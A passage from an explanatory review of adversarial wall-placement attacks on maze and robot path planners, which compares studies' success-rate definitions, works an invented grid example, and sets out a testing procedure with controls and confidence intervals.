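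Vie and colleagues attacked a planner of this kind, D\* Lite, which repairs its plan when the map changes instead of starting again. Their attacker first found the most harmful wall in each of 500 practice mazes and stored the 3-by-3 pattern of cells around it. Then, as the agent crossed random 15-by-15 mazes, the attacker predicted the agent's next cell and put a wall there if the surroundings matched a stored pattern.

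| What the attacker knew | Success, one wall | Extra moves | Success, two walls | Extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's distance estimate and next move | 66.9% | 2.48 | 82.7% | 4.62 |
| The distance estimate only | 57.5% | 2.27 | 79.7% | 4.44 |
| Neither | 60.4% | 2.53 | 82.8% | 5.48 |

An attack counts as a success here if it lengthens the path or leaves the maze with no path, so some of the successful attacks would have stopped any planner. The delays were mostly small. The agent couldn't move diagonally, so every delay was an even number of moves. If the averages cover only delayed runs, at least three quarters of the delays that the best-informed attacker caused with one wall were exactly two moves.

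Knowing more about the planner hardly helped the attacker. Vie and colleagues point out that an agent has so few possible moves that the attacker can usually guess the next one. The weak points may also come from the maze rather than from D\* Lite. Their preliminary analysis of other planning programs suggested that vulnerability depends more on the problem than on the algorithm.

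## What the reported success rates measure

A success rate depends on what counts as a success and who decides. The main studies differ on both, and on what information the attacker can read. The last column of this table lists comparisons other than runs on the original map.

| Study | Target planner | Attacker uses | Aim | What counts | Judge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test of the distance rules | VIN | map and path | change the path | any visible difference | people | random cells in selected areas |
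| Wang and colleagues | VIN | map and path | change the path | missed goal or very different route | program with an image classifier | none |
| Xiang and colleagues | Q-learning | path and Q-values | disturb path finding | "interference" | unclear | none known |
| Bai and colleagues | DQN in training | Q-values | disturb path finding | "interference" | unclear | none known |
| Chen and colleagues | A3C | state values | stop or delay the agent | missed goal or too much time | formula | Q-learning agent, no random walls |
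| Ruderman and colleagues | 3D maze agents | results of runs | find the worst mazes | low success rate | simulator | other agents |
| Dennis and colleagues | navigator in training | two navigators' returns | raise regret | no threshold | reward formula | second navigator |
| Szvoren and colleagues | A\* | map and A\* | delay the robot | extra travel time | clock | none |
| *Occluding the Solution Space* | robot-arm planners | robot's geometry and scene | remove every path | no plan within five seconds | planning program | random boxes |

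### Why 36.7%, 70% and 92–97% can't be ranked

The reported success rates for a VIN (36.7%), Q-learning (70%) and A3C (92% to 97%) are percentages of different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the VIN is the most robust and A3C the least.

Wang and colleagues put one obstacle on each of 5,000 maps, so their 36.7% success rate is a share of maps. It estimates how often blocking a single cell on a random map makes a VIN miss the goal or take a very different route.

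Xiang and colleagues' 70% is the share of predicted cells that can disturb the agent. It measures how well their score picks cells, not how easily the agent fails. Suppose a map has 700 free cells. If only ten of them can disturb the agent and the score predicts exactly those ten, its precision is 100%, even though the agent is very robust. If 500 of them can disturb the agent, an attacker who picks cells at random will average 71% precision.

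Chen and colleagues report success rates of 92% to 97%, measured as a share of candidate walls. Each wall can be several cells long, and the agent encounters it on the only map used in its training. A VIN navigating an unfamiliar map with one blocked cell has a quite different task.

Changing the unit can even reverse the order. Suppose an attacker tries ten obstacles on each of Wang and colleagues' maps, one at a time, and each works with a probability of 36.7%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one works is

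$$1-(1-0.367)^{10}\approx 0.99.$$

The real figure would be lower because some maps are hard to attack wherever the obstacle goes. Still, counting the maps on which at least one of ten obstacles worked might give a higher success rate for the VIN than Chen and colleagues reported for A3C.

A single paper can also use two meanings of success. *Occluding the Solution Space* defines a successful attack as one that leaves the robot arm no valid path, but its experiment measures how often a planner returns a plan in a single five-second attempt, with 500 runs per setting. One planner, PRM\*, links randomly sampled arm positions into a network of safe movements. In one scene with one added box, it still returned a plan in 71.2% of runs.

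If the box stood in the same place every time, those 356 plans prove that a valid path remained. The attack then failed by the paper's own definition, and PRM\* missed an existing path in the other 144 runs. But PRM\* nearly always succeeded in the control runs with a randomly placed box, so the attacker's choice of position did make planning harder.

### Two obstacles on one map

On this invented map, A and B are free cells that an attacker might block. The planner can't move diagonally.

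```
     1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
 a   . . . . . . . . .
 b   . . . . # . . . .
 c   . . . . # . . . .
 d   S . . . A . . . G
 e   . . . B # . . . .
```

On the original map, the planner takes the shortest path to the goal, which is 8 moves through the door at A.

Blocking A closes the door. The only other way through the wall is in row a, so the shortest path grows to 14 moves, and the planner takes 14.

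Blocking B leaves row d open, so the shortest path is still 8 moves. But the planner goes to d4, then alternates between d3 and d4 until the tester stops it after 100 moves.

We can score both attacks with Chen and colleagues' formula, using the number of moves as time, a threshold of 12, and the weights of 0.25 and 0.75 that fit their published scores. Obstacle A scores 0.25 × (14 − 12) = 0.5. After obstacle B, the planner ends in d3, six cells from the goal, so obstacle B scores 0.25 × (100 − 12) + 0.75 × 6 = 26.5.

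| Criterion | Obstacle A | Obstacle B |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference between the paths | success | success |
| Wang and colleagues' classes | failure (detour) | success (unreached) |
| Chen and colleagues' formula | success (0.5) | success (26.5) |
| No valid path remains | failure | failure |
| Delay | 6 moves | more than 92 moves |
| Shortest-path increase | 6 moves | 0 moves |
| Planner excess | 0 moves | more than 92 moves |

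After A, the planner did what a perfect planner would do, yet two of the criteria count A as a successful attack. Under those criteria, an attacker who only closed doors could report a success rate of 100% without finding a fault. The requirement that no path remains instead misses the obvious fault that B reveals.

Wang and colleagues' classes are correct for both obstacles, but only because this detour stays within three rows of the original path. On a larger map, a perfect planner's detour could differ from it enough to count as a fork.

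The last two rows separate the planner's effect from the map's. The planner never reaches the goal after B, but the 100-move limit still gives a lower bound on its excess, because its path must be longer than 100 moves and the best path takes 8.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that automates part of this comparison. AIProbe varies the environment and the task, searches for a safe plan without using the agent's model, and then runs the agent. It attributes a failure to the agent if the search finds a safe plan, and to the environment if no safe plan exists. Mehta and colleagues observe that testers often automatically assume the agent is at fault.

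AIProbe would attribute the loop after B to the planner and report no fault after A. If someone blocked both A and a5, it would attribute the failure to the map. But its search accepts any safe plan, however long, so it doesn't measure planner excess. A planner that wandered for 60 moves before arriving would pass unless the tester separately defined wandering as undesirable.

### A memorised route

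An agent trained on one map may have memorised a sequence of moves instead of learning to navigate, in which case a wall across its route would stop it. This could also explain why an agent loops even on a map where the shortest path is unchanged.

The clearest example comes from a privacy study, *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019), in which Pan, Wang and colleagues trained a DQN to cross a grid map that it saw from above. When they removed all the obstacles inside the map, the agent still followed the same path around where the obstacles had been, even though its input showed an empty room.

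Pan and colleagues show this for one map and don't report how often it happens. The old path may also still be one of the shortest when the room is empty, so keeping to it is not always a mistake. A tester can make the result clearer by starting with a map that forces a detour. For example, an agent could train on the map above with A blocked and learn the 14-move route. With every obstacle removed, the shortest path takes 8 moves, so an agent that still took 14 would have a planner excess of 6.

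Their main experiment provides broader evidence that a trained agent can retain the map it trained on. They tried to reconstruct floor plans from the behaviour of agents that had trained in them. A genetic algorithm generated possible floor plans, computed the best moves for each, and kept the plans whose best moves most closely matched the agent's. For agents trained with policy gradients (methods that, like A3C, adjust move probabilities directly), the reconstructions correctly labelled an average of 95.83% of cells as free or blocked. If the agents had learned a rule that worked in any building, their moves should have fitted many floor plans about equally well.

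However, the inputs limited what these agents could learn. They received only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, not the goal's position, so they had to learn from experience where to go to reach the fixed goal on each map. Missing inputs explain less about the DQN that received an overhead view of the map, because its view showed that the obstacles had gone. But training on one map had never rewarded it for using that information.

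Memorisation fits the A3C results well, because each agent had trained only on the clean version of the map it was crossing. It would also explain why walls worked almost anywhere along the middle of the band. It doesn't explain the VIN results, since a planner can't have memorised routes through random maps it has never seen. The DQN that Bai and colleagues attacked was still learning, so it is also less likely to have been following a fixed route.

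Training on many maps can prevent this kind of memorisation, as it did for more recent navigators such as those that Mead and colleagues trained. But an agent that generalises to new mazes can still get stuck behind a single large wall, as Bhatt and colleagues found with the agent they tested.

An agent may also learn a shortcut that works in more mazes than a fixed route but in fewer than a general skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that agents may fail suddenly if they pursue imperfect proxies, which are aims that only roughly match the intended one. The left-hand rule that ACCEL's agents roughly followed is such a proxy for reaching the goal. A test on thousands of new mazes wouldn't reveal the rule's weakness if the walls in each maze were all connected.

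A tester can distinguish these explanations by changing the map in a few ways. An agent that has memorised a route will keep to it when the obstacles are removed, and will probably go to the old goal when the goal moves. An agent that follows walls will change its route when the obstacles are removed, but may circle a free-standing wall. If the agent handles all of these changes and still loops after obstacle B, it is more likely to be misjudging cells near an obstacle.

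### Why the failure still matters

A warehouse manager may not care whether a robot paces back and forth in front of a new pallet because it memorised a route or because it misjudged the value of a cell. In either case, the robot is a hazard or at least a nuisance.

The A3C results matter even if they show only memorisation. An agent that can cross only one arrangement of obstacles should not be deployed where people leave pallets in the aisles. A test that reveals this limitation before deployment is useful even if its attack method is no better than placing walls at random.

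But the cause of a failure affects what the manager should do next. An agent that has memorised a route needs practice on other maps, and a planner with inaccurate values near obstacles may need a different network. Mehta and colleagues point out that if the pallet has blocked the last path, training won't help and someone has to move the pallet.

The cause of an agent's failure also limits what we can infer about other agents. Chen and colleagues present their results as a weakness of A3C path finding in general, but an A3C agent trained on thousands of mazes might go around the same walls easily, and a DQN trained on one map might fail as often as their agents did.

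The manager also can't work out from the success rate alone how often the robot will fail. If a suitable wall blocks the robot's route by accident on one trip in 1,000, and the robot fails on 95% of those trips, it will fail for this reason about once in 1,050 trips. If an attacker is trying to stop the robot, the attacker decides how often the wall appears, so 95% is the more relevant figure.

### A checking procedure

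The following steps separate the effects of planner faults, map changes and chance. They require a grid map small enough to search completely.

1. Run breadth-first search on each attacked map, with the same movement rules as the planner. If there is no path, discard the map, because every planner would fail on it. Random generators can produce many such maps. In one of AIProbe's test environments, for example, the number of dangerous lava cells can be anything from zero to the whole grid. On a large grid without diagonal moves, randomly placed obstacles usually cut off distant cells once they fill more than about 41% of the area. A search with a depth limit, like AIProbe's, can miss a long path, so its failure to find one is weaker evidence.

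2. Compute the shortest-path increase and the planner excess, to divide any delay between the map and the planner. If the planner doesn't arrive, report that separately.

3. Run the planner on the original map again, with the same time limit. Without this step, the attack would get the credit for failures that were already there.

4. On the same maps, try equally many random obstacles of the same size and shape, and redraw any that close the last path. This shows how much the choice of position adds. If random obstacles do almost as much harm, the planner is fragile but the attack method has contributed little.

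5. Repeat the test with new random seeds, both for the runs and for training. New seeds for the runs show whether this planner fails reliably. Planners retrained from scratch show whether the weakness belongs to the training method or to one set of weights.

6. Report a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. A percentage from 18 trials looks just as precise on the page as one from 18,000.

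Corsi and colleagues give another reason for the fifth step. Across thousands of trained agents, they found that the regions of unsafe inputs could move unpredictably during training. After more training, an obstacle that used to defeat the planner may therefore be harmless, and a different one may have become dangerous. The tester should choose new obstacles for each retrained planner as well as trying the old ones.

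Here is how the first four steps could change a headline figure. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Maps | Planner misses the goal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen obstacle per map | 400 | 140 | 35.0% |
| Without the 20 unsolvable maps | 380 | 120 | 31.6% |
| Without 10 maps that the planner also fails before the attack | 370 | 110 | 29.7% |
| One random obstacle per map, same 370 maps | 370 | 37 | 10.0% |

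Under attack, the planner fails on 29.7% of the maps that have a free path and that it could cross before, although the attacker could have reported a success rate of 35%. Random obstacles make it fail on 10%, so choosing the position adds about 20 percentage points. The failures caused by random obstacles are still planner failures, because those maps are solvable too, but they don't show that the attack is good at finding weak places.

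For the last step, Chen and colleagues' 94.44% for 10-by-10 maps makes a good example, since it may be 17 successes out of 18 walls on a single map. For a share $p$ of $n$ trials, a standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

With $p=17/18$ and $n=18$, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 74% to 99%. All ten rates that Chen and colleagues report for different map sizes lie inside this range. If the figure comes from one map, it can't show whether their attack works better on small maps than on large ones.

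Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 18 walls as independent trials, although all of them were tested on the same map with the same agent. If that agent happened to learn a poor route, most of the walls would succeed for that same reason.

Testing more maps and more trained agents adds much more information than testing extra walls on the same map. Twenty maps with 50 walls each give 1,000 results, but if a planner tends to pass or fail nearly all the walls on a map, those results are worth little more than 20 independent ones. A tester can account for this with a bootstrap. A program draws 20 maps at random from the 20 tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate from all the walls on the maps it drew. After a few thousand repetitions, the tester reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated rates.
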